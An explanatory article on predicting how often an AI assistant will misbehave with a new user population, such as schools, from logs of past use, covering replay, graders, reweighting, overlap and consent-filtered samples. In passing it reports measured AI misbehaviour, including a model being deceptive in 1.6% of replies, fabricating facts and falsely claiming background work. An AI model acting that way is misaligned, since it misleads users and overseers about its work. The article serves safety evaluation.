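# Predicting how an AI system will behave with new users from logs of past use

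## What interaction logs record and what they are asked to predict

Predicting an AI system's behaviour from logs means using records of past use to estimate how often the system will do something, usually something unwanted, with new users. For example, a company that runs a chat assistant for the general public may want to offer it to schools. An auditor may want to use a public collection of conversations from 2023 to estimate how often a current model would give bad advice to a bank's customers. In both cases, the logs come from one group of users (the source population) and the prediction is about another (the target population). The auditor's task is harder because the model has changed as well as the users, and a forecast that doesn't separate the two changes is very hard to interpret.

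### What a log contains

An interaction log is a stored record of what users sent, what the system replied and, for systems that act through software, which tools they called. WildChat is a public example. Wenting Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and asked users in return for permission to collect and release the transcripts. *WildChat* (2024) describes data in which each turn contains the user's request, the whole conversation before it, and the chatbot's response. The team also kept the user's IP address (the network address of the connection) and the request headers, which show the browser version and the languages it accepts. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists its other fields, which include the model, the time, the number of turns,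 the detected language, moderation results, and the country and state. Researchers can use the location fields to select a rough population, as the Australian study did when it filtered on country to get its 37,845 conversations.

Coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands in a software project, produce much longer logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a far larger collection, drawn mostly from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Each session log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result, with an average of about 45 tool calls per session. Much of a coding agent's input is tool output rather than users' words, so even a perfect description of the new users would cover only part of the agent's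 future inputs.

### What a log leaves out

Logs contain little information about who the user is. Zhao and colleagues hashed the IP addresses before release, replacing each with a fixed code that is hard to reverse, and did not link one person's conversations together. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the hashed addresses as stand-ins for people, after discarding those that looked like shared networks because they had more than three countries, states or languages, or more than 161 conversations. That removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. The remaining data averaged fewer than 1.4 conversations per address, and the paper treats its user-level results with caution. The logs also have no fields for age or occupation, so they don't distinguish a pupil from a parent who types the same essay question in the same house.

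Logs also mostly omit what the user did next, such as whether a student handed in the essay. WildChat's users gave no ratings, so the data can show only whether they continued the conversation, as *Worth the Wait* (2026) points out. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe a more basic gap, the "partial-label" problem, in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Each entry in their Yahoo! news logs held some information about the visitor, the article on display, and whether the visitor clicked, but nothing about how that visitor would have reacted to any other article. Similarly, a chat log contains a user's reaction to the reply the assistant gave, but not to other replies it might have given.

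Logs can also omit the state of outside tools. A log may show that an agent searched the web and got ten results, but it does not preserve the web as it stood that day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. To re-run coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, they sampled from the subset of traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

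Finally, people choose which conversations a log includes. The public release of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, which limits its use for forecasting toxic replies. *SWE-chat* depends on developers who install a logging tool and commit its checkpoints, which, according to *AgentLogs*, skews the sample toward sessions that ended well. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT traffic from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, and every conversation with a file attached. They state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. A forecast for schools based on the same data would miss conversations with uploaded worksheets.

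### Prefixes, graders and behaviour rates

A prefix is a logged conversation up to and including one user message. Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from the eligible traffic and cut each conversation after the chosen message, so a conversation with six user messages can supply six prefixes. Replay means holding the prefix fixed and generating the next reply with the system under study. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation.

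Sampling this way makes the reply the unit of measurement, so people who write a lot count for more. A small rate per reply can also be a large rate per person. If a behaviour appears in 1 in every 1,000 replies, someone who receives 100 replies has nearly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it at least once, assuming that occurrences are independent, which they rarely are.

A grader is the fixed procedure, usually a language model with a written rubric, that labels whether a reply shows the behaviour. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label the final reply for each of 20 categories, from hateful content to falsely claiming that work is under way in the background. Some of these definitions require more than the visible text. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that the information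 is not true. An outside auditor usually has no access to that reasoning and must use a weaker test.

Graders also make mistakes, and when a behaviour is uncommon, false positives can match or outnumber the real cases. If a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other replies, the measured rate will be about 200 per 100,000, double the true rate.

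The behaviour rate is the share of replies that the grader flags, usually given per 100,000, so published figures in other forms need converting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, estimates that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, or about 1,600 per 100,000. These two figures measure different things. The deception figure combines several behaviours and comes from live traffic in a trial before the full release. The harassment figure comes from replay and describes the model alone. OpenAI expects the real violation rate to be lower because other safety layers act on the model's output. Anyone forecasting for schools therefore has to decide whether to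 count everything the model writes or only what pupils see.

### The rate as a sum

Suppose a chat assistant has 200,000 logged replies, and a grader has checked each one for an unwanted behaviour, such as presenting an invented fact as true. Half the replies are about coding, a fifth are homework help and the rest are personal advice. The developer is about to offer the assistant to schools and expects a very different mix there. Later sections reuse these invented numbers.

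| Kind of context | Logged replies | Share of logs | Flagged replies | Rate per 100,000 | Expected share in schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100,000 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Homework | 40,000 | 20% | 160 | 400 | 75% |
| Personal advice | 60,000 | 30% | 30 | 50 | 15% |
| All | 200,000 | 100% | 290 | 145 | 100% |

The overall rate is a weighted average. Write p(k) for the share of replies that fall in context k, and r(k) for the behaviour rate within that context. Then

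R = Σₖ p(k) × r(k)

and for the logs, R = 0.50 × 100 + 0.20 × 400 + 0.30 × 50 = 145 per 100,000.

The analyst can define contexts as coarsely or as finely as they like. At the finest level, every prefix is its own context. Replay works at this level. It uses a uniform sample of prefixes, which reflects the source population's mix, so averaging the grader's labels estimates R without any need for categories. Categories become useful when the mix changes, because a developer usually knows the future mix only in broad terms, such as "mostly homework".

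The mix of cases in a log can reverse an apparent effect. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Bing search pages with at least two ads at the top. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad had a high predicted chance of a click, and on 6.2% of pages where that chance was low. When the pages were also split by the second ad's predicted chance of a click, a strong top ad went with fewer clicks on the second ad in both groups: 4.8% against 5.1% for weaker second ads, and 15.6% against 18.1% for stronger ones. The combined figures pointed the other way because pages with a strong top ad included more strong second ads, 500 out of 2,000 against 176. Bottou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the user's intention, which the log does not record, since people who are searching for something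 to buy click more on every ad.

### What can change

Let S stand for the source population and T for the target. The gap between their two rates splits exactly into two parts:

R_T − R_S = Σₖ [p_T(k) − p_S(k)] × r_S(k) + Σₖ p_T(k) × [r_T(k) − r_S(k)]

The first part is the effect of the new mix at the old rates. If only the mix changes, so that the system behaves as before on any given recorded input, the change is called covariate shift. The developer can then take r_S from the logs and needs only a good estimate of the new mix. In the schools example, the new mix alone would raise the rate from 145 to about 318.

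The second part is harder, because it depends on rates that nobody has yet observed. r(k) can change if the developer replaces the model, or if the new users differ in ways the log doesn't capture. For example, a homework request from a twelve-year-old may differ from one sent by the university students in the logs. This second kind of change is a conditional shift, where the behaviour rate differs even among inputs that look the same in the recorded data. It can cause a large forecast error when the affected context makes up a large share of use. If the true homework rate among pupils were 600 rather than 400, the schools forecast would be too low by 150 per 100,000. The same error in the original population would have changed the total by only 40.

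A change of model and a change of users can have the same effect on the formula, but they require different evidence. A developer can run a new model on old prefixes before release, which is mostly what Williams and colleagues did. Nobody can observe new pupils in advance, so they describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

The mix, p(k), is not fully separate from the rates, because it depends partly on how users respond to the system's behavior. Pupils who discover that the assistant will write a whole essay may start asking for whole essays, and pupils who find it useless may leave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the Williams study, lists this user adaptation as a major concern. Bottou and colleagues explicitly assumed it away by asking what would have happened under a different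 model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They recommended tracking separate measures of user and advertiser satisfaction to see how far the assumption holds.

The tools and the measuring procedure can also change. A school may block web search, which changes what the assistant does with the same question. If a developer revises the grader between two measurements, r(k) changes even if the model and its users behave as before. After OpenAI's graders changed, Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on a set of deliberately difficult prompts before comparing them with later models' scores.

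### Where the method came from

Replay started with systems that pick from a short list. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched the idea, and Li and colleagues worked it out and tested it on Yahoo!'s front page. Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles to some of its visitors. To test a new selection rule, the team kept only the logged visits where the rule would have picked the article the visitor saw. The click rate among those visits came close to the rate in live use. Bottou and colleagues then framed such questions in terms of cause and effect, using Bing's advertising as their case. They distinguished replaying from reweighting. Replaying requires the analyst to be able to run every step between the change and the measurement. Reweighting, which counts some recorded cases more heavily than others, can work when a step is unknown. In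 advertising, the engineers knew how their own ad engine worked but not how users would respond.

Chat assistants write free text, so a log is unlikely to contain the exact reply a new model would give. But if the behaviour in question is visible in the reply, or in the reasoning behind it, the developer can measure it without the user's reaction. The developer can run both the model and the grader again, which meets Bottou's condition for replaying, except for the tools. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published work on this approach, using ChatGPT traffic, in December 2025. OpenAI then tried the method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, by regenerating the last reply in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. The full study followed in June, with a median error of about 1.5×. From Yahoo! to ChatGPT, these tests mainly changed the system and kept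 roughly the same users, which is the reverse of the schools problem. Bottou and colleagues mention a connection between the two in passing, since the weighting they apply to a changed ad engine is the same tool that statisticians already used for covariate shift.

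## Deciding whether the logs can answer the question

The schools forecast of about 318 per 100,000, which combines the old behaviour rates with the expected new mix, is right only if four conditions hold. The logs must contain every kind of request that pupils will send. The system must misbehave as often on a pupil's request as on a logged request that looks the same in the data. The expected mix must still hold once pupils are used to the assistant. The tools and the grader must be the same in both settings. A developer should check these conditions before modelling, since more logs of the same kind won't fix one that fails.

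### The conditions in formal terms

Medical researchers face the same problem when they have trial results from one population and want to know how a treatment would work in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, the New York result is

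P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The star marks New York, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment rather than observing who chooses it. For an AI system, x is the model, y is the unwanted behaviour and z is the context, so the formula becomes R_T = Σₖ p_T(k) × r_S(k), which is how the 318 was calculated.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalising a result and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. They propose a selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects that marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that its mechanism is the same in both. In the schools case, the analyst would certainly mark the topic of the request, but would have to decide whether to mark the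 behaviour itself. If they leave it unmarked, a critic can see that assumption in the diagram.

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions. Three concern the trial itself, and random assignment normally secures them. Replay gives a developer much the same security, because they can run the model they want to study on every prefix. The other two concern the move to a new population:

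- Overlap: p_S(k) > 0 for every context k where p_T(k) > 0.
- The same behaviour given what the log records: r_T(k) = r_S(k) for each of those contexts.

Dahabreh and colleagues describe the equal-outcome condition as strong and untestable, and they want analysts to judge both conditions from knowledge of the subject. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) explains that the equal-outcome condition can't be tested because nobody has outcomes from the target population. Overlap can be tested in principle, though this gets difficult when the data has many features.

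The remaining two conditions are easy to miss because the notation doesn't show them. The mix p_T(k) must be the one under the system that the developer will release, and r(k) must refer to the same tools and the same grader on both sides.

### Overlap and the selection of logs

If pupils send a kind of request that never occurs in the logs, the logs provide no past rate for predicting how the assistant will respond to it. The best way to check for overlap is to compare the logs with a sample of real requests from pupils, even a small one. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to estimate, from a record's features, how likely the record is to come from the source data, which here would be the logs. Scores close to 0 or 1 indicate poor overlap, and the paper suggests predicting only where overlap is adequate.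 A developer with no sample could ask teachers what pupils would use the assistant for and search the logs for those uses.

The formal condition requires only a share above zero, which is too weak in practice. With 20 logged replies in a context and a true rate of 400 per 100,000, the expected number of flagged replies is 0.08. The analyst would very likely see none and learn very little.

Overlap often fails because of decisions made before the analyst saw any data. Dahabreh and colleagues describe how a trial narrows its population in stages: investigators set eligibility rules, invite some of the eligible people, and enrol those who agree. Logs narrow similarly. The product determines who can appear in them, users choose whether to share their data, and researchers drop some of what remains. Williams and colleagues applied such filters to the traffic for their replay study. In *How People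 Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied an overlapping set of filters to about 1.1 million conversations, from which they estimated what people use ChatGPT for.

| What the logs leave out | Who left it out | Target populations that become hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of data use | Both | People with confidential work or strong views on privacy |
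| Temporary Chats | Williams and colleagues | People with questions they don't want on record |
| Employee traffic | Williams and colleagues | The developer's own staff |
| Workplace and education plans | Chatterji and colleagues (Business, Enterprise and Education); Williams and colleagues (Enterprise) | Company staff, and schools with their own plan |
| API traffic | Williams and colleagues | Customers of other companies' products built on the model |
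| Conversations with attachments | Williams and colleagues | People who work from contracts, spreadsheets or worksheets |
| Users who give their age as under 18 | Chatterji and colleagues | Pupils |
| Logged-out users, deleted conversations, banned accounts | Chatterji and colleagues | Casual users, and people who set out to misuse the system |

The messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied are a weak basis for the schools developer's forecast. About 10% of them ask for tutoring or teaching, but the study leaves out self-declared minors and the Education plan.

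An exclusion doesn't always rule out a forecast. According to Dahabreh and colleagues, a trial's result can extend to people who were ineligible for it if the eligibility rule doesn't affect the outcome after accounting for everything else. Their example is a trial limited to certain places, where location itself may not matter. A chatbot's subscription plan could be similar, because the same model with the same settings should answer a typed homework question the same way on a free or paid plan. Excluding conversations with attachments is different, because the file is part of what the model reads.

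### What consent does to the sample

People who refuse to share their data probably differ from those who share it. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Almost all were concerned about privacy, but whether they acted on that concern depended on what they knew, such as the provider's policy on training. Those who opt out are therefore probably better informed than those who stay in. When choosing between hypothetical plans, respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and the value rose with the sensitivity of the task. If real choices follow the same pattern, the logs will underrepresent sensitive conversations.

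The effect of excluding users from the logs depends on how much of the target population they make up. Suppose excluded users receive a tenth of all replies, and the behaviour is twice as common in those replies as in the rest. The rate for the whole product would be only 10% higher than the logs indicate, but the rate for a target population made up entirely of such users would be twice as high.

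The developer can't look at the excluded conversations to find out which case applies, because that would use data that people declined to share. Getting better coverage requires new permission from those people. Even with the conversations they were allowed to use, Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and published only aggregate results. They also warn that privacy updates can change which data is available, so two samples taken months apart may differ because the rules changed.

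Data donation is one way to get logs that the operator hasn't filtered. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from Chatterji's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their full ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's own machine removed names and contact details before the upload. This produced 202,590 conversations with self-reported age and gender. But the donors came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and two-thirds of them were men. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella present their results as describing this group, not the four countries.

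Researchers also remove people from logs for good reasons. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) drops everyone with fewer than five conversations to study repeated use. In the first week of a school launch, almost all users would have had fewer than five conversations.

### How much user populations differ

The target population is the people who will use the system, who are usually only part of a larger group. Zou weights her survey to match AI users rather than all US adults, because adoption rises with education and falls with age. Similarly, the schools developer needs requests from the pupils who will use the assistant, not from pupils in general.

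Different AI products have quite different users. In Zou's survey, people who mainly use Anthropic's assistant Claude were 33 years old on average, against 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Google's Gemini. Claude was the main tool for 33% of coding tasks but only 7% of users overall. Zou works for a company, Profound, and her figures are self-reported, but usage data also show a difference. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, and they cite a figure of 33% for work-related Claude conversations. These two percentages have different bases, so the real gap is probably smaller, but logs from one assistant are still a poor guide to the mix of users and tasks on another.

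Broad categories can hide differences between countries. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations into OpenAI's 24 standard topics, the mix looked much like OpenAI's global figures, with practical guidance the largest group at 28.8%. They then clustered each country's conversations separately. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan (7.2%), and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0%). Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil and weren't among the top 15 clusters in any other country studied. Questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice both count as practical guidance, so an analyst who used only the standard topics might conclude that the mix had hardly changed.

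Differences in use between countries also depend on the product. In the third edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Brazilian users turned to Claude for translation and language learning about six times more than the global average. Among the donated ChatGPT histories, Pakistan led in translation. The comparisons aren't like for like, but they suggest that "users in Brazil" is too loose a description of a target population because it leaves out the product.

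The dates of the logs matter too. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that in its chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Logs from the summer holidays could also be misleading about use during a school term.

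Few studies show how such differences affect a forecast. The closest comparison is by Williams and colleagues, who predicted the behaviour rates of three GPT-5-series models from recent ChatGPT traffic and, separately, from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The average multiplicative error was 1.75× with recent traffic and 2.44× with WildChat. WildChat's conversations are older as well as from different users, so the difference in users may not explain the whole gap. Still, the forecasts from WildChat, a public collection, were usually of the right order of magnitude.

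### The same behaviour given what the log records

Correcting for the mix of tasks isn't enough if people do the same task in different ways. In Anthropic's June report, sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, scored an average of 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides on its own. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from users delegating more of the same task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Part of the gap remained when the products ran the same model. An analyst who predicted Claude Code's autonomy from chat logs, correcting only for type of output, would have missed most of the difference.

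Results also vary with the person asking. The March edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers a week of Claude use in February. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports its finding that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after adjustment for task type, model, country and use case. Experienced users may write clearer requests or give up less easily, so the finding doesn't show that Claude treats them differently. The cause matters less for forecasting, because logs full of experienced users will probably make the assistant look better than it will be for pupils on their first day.

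Who is typing affects the model's reply only through the input, which includes the conversation, the developer's instructions, any attached files, and in some products a memory of earlier chats or an age setting on the account. Two people with the same input will get replies drawn from the same distribution. So if the log kept the full input and the analyst compared whole prefixes, the condition would hold for any behaviour that the grader can judge from the reply. It fails when the log omits part of the input or when the analyst groups prefixes into broad contexts such as "homework". It can also fail when the label depends on the person. For example, the same dieting advice is acceptable for an adult and harmful for a child.

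### A worked case with a hidden trait

Suppose that age affects the behaviour rate in homework help, and that the logs don't record it. Perhaps minors ask vaguer questions, and the assistant fills the gaps with invented facts. The true position, which the analyst can't see, is this:

| Homework replies | Number in logs | Flagged | Rate per 100,000 | Share of homework in logs | Share of homework in schools |
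|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To adults | 36,000 | 126 | 350 | 90% | 10% |
| To minors | 4,000 | 34 | 850 | 10% | 90% |
| All | 40,000 | 160 | 400 | 100% | 100% |

The analyst sees only the bottom row and uses a rate of 400. Correcting for topic alone gives

0.10 × 100 + 0.75 × 400 + 0.15 × 50 = 317.5 per 100,000.

In schools, though, the homework rate will be 0.10 × 350 + 0.90 × 850 = 800, and the overall rate will be

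0.10 × 100 + 0.75 × 800 + 0.15 × 50 = 617.5 per 100,000.

The forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.9, even though the logs include minors, the topic shares are exactly right, and the model responds to any given request as it did before. Ten times as many logs would make the estimate of 400 more precise without correcting the error.

In general, the rate within a context is an average over the hidden trait:

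r(k) = Σₐ q(a | k) × r(k, a)

where q(a | k) is the share of replies in context k that go to group a. The average changes only if the groups have different rates and their shares change. A trait that differs greatly between the two populations does no harm if it has no effect on the behaviour, and the same is true of a trait that has a large effect but is equally common in both.

Pearl and Bareinboim have an example with the same structure. Researchers record each person's language skill but not their age, which determines how they respond to the treatment. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than an equally skilled person in Los Angeles, so the results for each skill level don't carry over. Researchers can't tell from the data whether the cities differ in age or only in how early people acquire the skill. The two explanations require different formulas, and researchers need outside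 knowledge to choose between them.

The analyst can at least work out how much the assumption matters. Suppose they know from a survey that about 10% of logged homework replies go to minors, and that the share in schools will be 90%. If minors have half the adult rate, the overall forecast is 191 per 100,000. It is 318 if the rates are equal, 536 if the minors' rate is double, and 1,003 if it is five times as high. Without an assumption about the ratio, the forecast could be anywhere from 51 to 2,718, because the 160 flagged homework replies could all have gone to adults or all to minors. With a range this wide, the analyst has good reason to collect more information before publishing a figure.

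Knowing the age group of a sample of consenting users would help most, because the analyst could then split the homework row by age. An easier test is to take logged homework prefixes, change a detail that suggests age, such as the school year, and generate new replies to both versions. A difference between the replies would show that the model responds to that detail. But the test can't show what children ask, so finding no difference would not be enough to trust the 400.

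Good results within the source population don't offer much reassurance either. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues used a model trained on Flemish students to predict the missing financial literacy scores of students in Belgium's Walloon region. The model explained about 73% of the variation among the Flemish students, and reweighting them to resemble the Walloon students barely changed the predictions. The researchers take this as a hint that differences in the recorded characteristics were not a serious problem. But the predictions with and without reweighting both assume that students with the same recorded characteristics score alike in the two regions, so their agreement can't confirm that assumption.

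### Inputs that respond to the system

The transport formula assumes that the mix of contexts is set before the system acts. Pearl and Bareinboim show that it fails when the treatment affects z, as when z is a biological marker through which a drug affects a disease. The weights must then come from the distribution of z in the target population under the drug. For an assistant, they must come from the mix of requests that pupils will send after seeing how it replies.

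A user's fourth message in a logged conversation depends on the assistant's first three replies, so a different model would have led to a different fourth message. Opening messages are less affected by the model, although they can reflect what the user learned in earlier conversations. An analyst can therefore compute the forecast separately for opening messages and later ones. If the two forecasts differ widely, the result depends heavily on how users react to the assistant's replies.

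Williams and colleagues have some evidence on the size of the problem from running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2 and on prefixes from its own later conversations, keeping everything else the same. They estimate that if their test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5×. That error includes seasonal changes as well as users' reactions. This was a mild case, because one model replaced a similar one for largely the same customers. Pupils who are new to an assistant have more to learn about it, and only observing them for several weeks would show what they eventually ask for.

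### The same tools and the same grader

In medical terms, the source and target populations must receive the same version of the treatment. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) notes a weaker alternative, that the distribution of versions is the same in both populations. This suits AI products, which rarely exist in a single version. If a school blocks web search, the analyst could use only the logged replies made without a search. But the assistant probably searched when questions were harder, so the remaining replies would overstate how well it will do at the school.

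A simple check is to replay a model on its own logs. Because the users and the model are unchanged, any difference from the recorded rate beyond chance must come from the test environment or the grader. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and found that their largest errors came more from mismatches between the test environment and the real one than from changes in the prefixes. A developer whose replay fails this check should fix the test environment or the grader before predicting how a model will behave with new users.

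Both populations need to be graded by the same grader, but its accuracy may still differ between them. A grader that works well on adults' English may misread a child's spelling or a mixture of languages. Language also varies with the kind of conversation. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian donors, 88.6% of conversations that asked for a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those that expressed feelings or reflections. A grader tested only in English would therefore be least reliable on the more personal conversations. Developers can detect such differences by having people label a sample of replies from each population and comparing the grader's errors.

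The estimate of the new mix needs the same care. If teachers count an essay on a novel as homework but the classifier that sorted the logs labels it as writing, the figures of 75% homework in schools and 20% in the logs measure different things.

### Choosing a remedy

The schools forecast has several problems, and the developer should start with the one that could change the total most. That is the homework rate among minors, because homework makes up three-quarters of expected use. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that outcome data from the target population, where it exists, can help to evaluate the assumptions. A pilot would supply that data, but it has to be large enough. A pilot with 20,000 homework replies should produce about 80 flagged replies if the true rate is 400 per 100,000 and about 160 if it is 800, which is an easy difference to detect. With 500 replies, the expected numbers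 are 2 and 4, which are too small to tell the two rates apart.

| What fails | Example in schools | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of recorded contexts changes | More homework, less coding | Reweight the logs |
| The developer replaces the model | A new model answers the same kinds of request | Replay logged prefixes through the new model, then reweight |
| The tools change | The school blocks web search | Replay with the school's settings, or simulate the tools |
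| The grader changes or is less accurate for the new users | Children's spelling confuses it | Check it against human labels from both groups, then regrade both sets with one procedure |
| A small part of the target use is missing from the logs | Questions about school rules | Simulate those requests and report them separately, or limit the forecast to the rest |
| Most of the target use is missing from the logs | Nearly every request comes with a worksheet | Run a pilot, and decline to forecast until it reports |
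| A hidden trait affects the rate, and some users agree to share it | Age, from a consenting sample | Split the contexts by the trait, then reweight |
| A hidden trait affects the rate, and nobody can record it | Age, where the law or the school forbids asking | Run a pilot, or publish a range and decline to give a single figure |
| Users change what they send in response to the system | Pupils learn that it writes whole essays | Simulate users for an early estimate, then run a pilot long enough for habits to settle |
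| The target users have not consented to any use of their data | Pupils whose school refuses all logging | Decline to forecast |

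## Measuring how the new users' inputs differ

Suppose a developer runs a small pilot in a few schools and collects 400 real inputs from pupils, but nobody has graded the replies yet. Comparing these inputs with the logs can show whether pupils ask for different things than past users did, and what those things are, but not how often the assistant will misbehave.

Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. The analyst assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability, the p-value, is below a level fixed in advance (usually 5%), the analyst concludes that the distributions differ.

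### Comparing category shares

The simplest test sorts both samples by topic with the same classifier and compares the counts. Suppose the pilot inputs include 40 about coding, 300 about homework and 60 asking for personal advice, while 400 random inputs from the logs include 200, 80 and 120. If the two samples shared one mix, each would have about 120, 190 and 90. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts O and these expected counts E:

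X² = Σ (O − E)² / E ≈ 254

With three categories, chance alone gives a value above 6 only 5% of the time, so the mix has clearly changed.

The size of the change matters more for the forecast. With 400 inputs, the homework share of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the old behaviour rates hold, the forecast is 318 per 100,000, plus or minus 14 because of uncertainty about the mix. Pupils' age could cause a much larger error, nearly doubling the rate.

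These margins assume the inputs are independent. If the 400 inputs came from 20 classmates writing the same essay, they would contain much less information about schools in general. It's better to take a few inputs from each of many pupils.

### Training a classifier to tell the two groups apart

Topic shares can't reveal differences within a topic. A classifier that reads the whole input can find differences that the analyst didn't think to look for. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

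1. Take equal numbers of inputs from each group, and label the logged inputs 0 and the pilot inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If the groups don't differ, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, so the accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the test set.

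The groups must be equal in size because a classifier that labelled every input "logs" would be 99.8% accurate on 200,000 logged inputs and 400 from the pilot. All of one pupil's inputs should also go in the same set, training or test, because otherwise the classifier may score well by recognising individual pupils.

In the schools example, suppose the classifier is given only the topic. Homework is the only topic that is more common in schools, so the best rule is to label every homework request "school" and everything else "logs". This rule is right for 75% of school inputs and 80% of logged ones. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, is 77.5%. On a test set of 400 inputs, random guessing would give an average of 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so this result is 11 standard deviations above chance.

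The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the classifier ranks inputs. It is the probability that a random school input gets a higher score than a random logged one, counting ties as half. Ranking homework first, then personal advice, then coding gives

0.75 × (0.80 + 0.10) + 0.15 × (0.50 + 0.15) + 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.80.

An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the classifier can't separate the groups at all, and 1 that it separates them perfectly.

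The scores for individual inputs also show where the groups differ, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out. The developer should read the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to schools. These may share a new kind of request, or only a greeting that the school's software inserts. If they share only the greeting, the developer should remove it and run the test again. The developer can also use the scores to weight the logs, because the ratio of the two groups' probabilities equals the classifier's odds times a known constant (*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, 2019).

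Training the classifier on homework requests alone is also useful, because it then can't rely on topic and any success must come from something else in the text. In the earlier example, minors sent 10% of the homework requests in the logs and 90% of those in schools. If the wording always revealed the writer's age, the classifier would reach a balanced accuracy of 90%. The developer would learn from this that "homework" covers two different groups, but not whether the assistant treats them differently.

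### What an AUC of 0.80 says about the behaviour rate

The classifier doesn't use replies as input, so the behaviour rate could rise, fall or stay the same for a given AUC. The topic mix changes in the same way in each row below.

| Rates for coding, homework and advice (per 100,000) | Rate in logs | Rate in schools |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 400, 50 (the schools example) | 145 | 318 |
| 400, 100, 50 (coding and homework swapped) | 235 | 123 |
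| 145, 145, 145 | 145 | 145 |

Balanced accuracy does limit how much the new mix of topics can change the overall rate. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences in topic shares, which is 0.55 in the schools example. The best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of ½ + D/2, and the new mix can change the overall rate by at most D times the gap between the highest and lowest topic rates. In the schools example, that limit is 0.55 × 350, or about 193 per 100,000, and the actual change is 173.

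This limit is much less useful for whole prompts than for broad topics. Some prompts may produce the behaviour almost every time and others never, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates could be close to 100,000 per 100,000. Even a D of 0.001, at which the best classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time, could then raise the overall rate by 100 per 100,000. A real classifier may also do worse than the best possible one, which would make D look smaller than it is.

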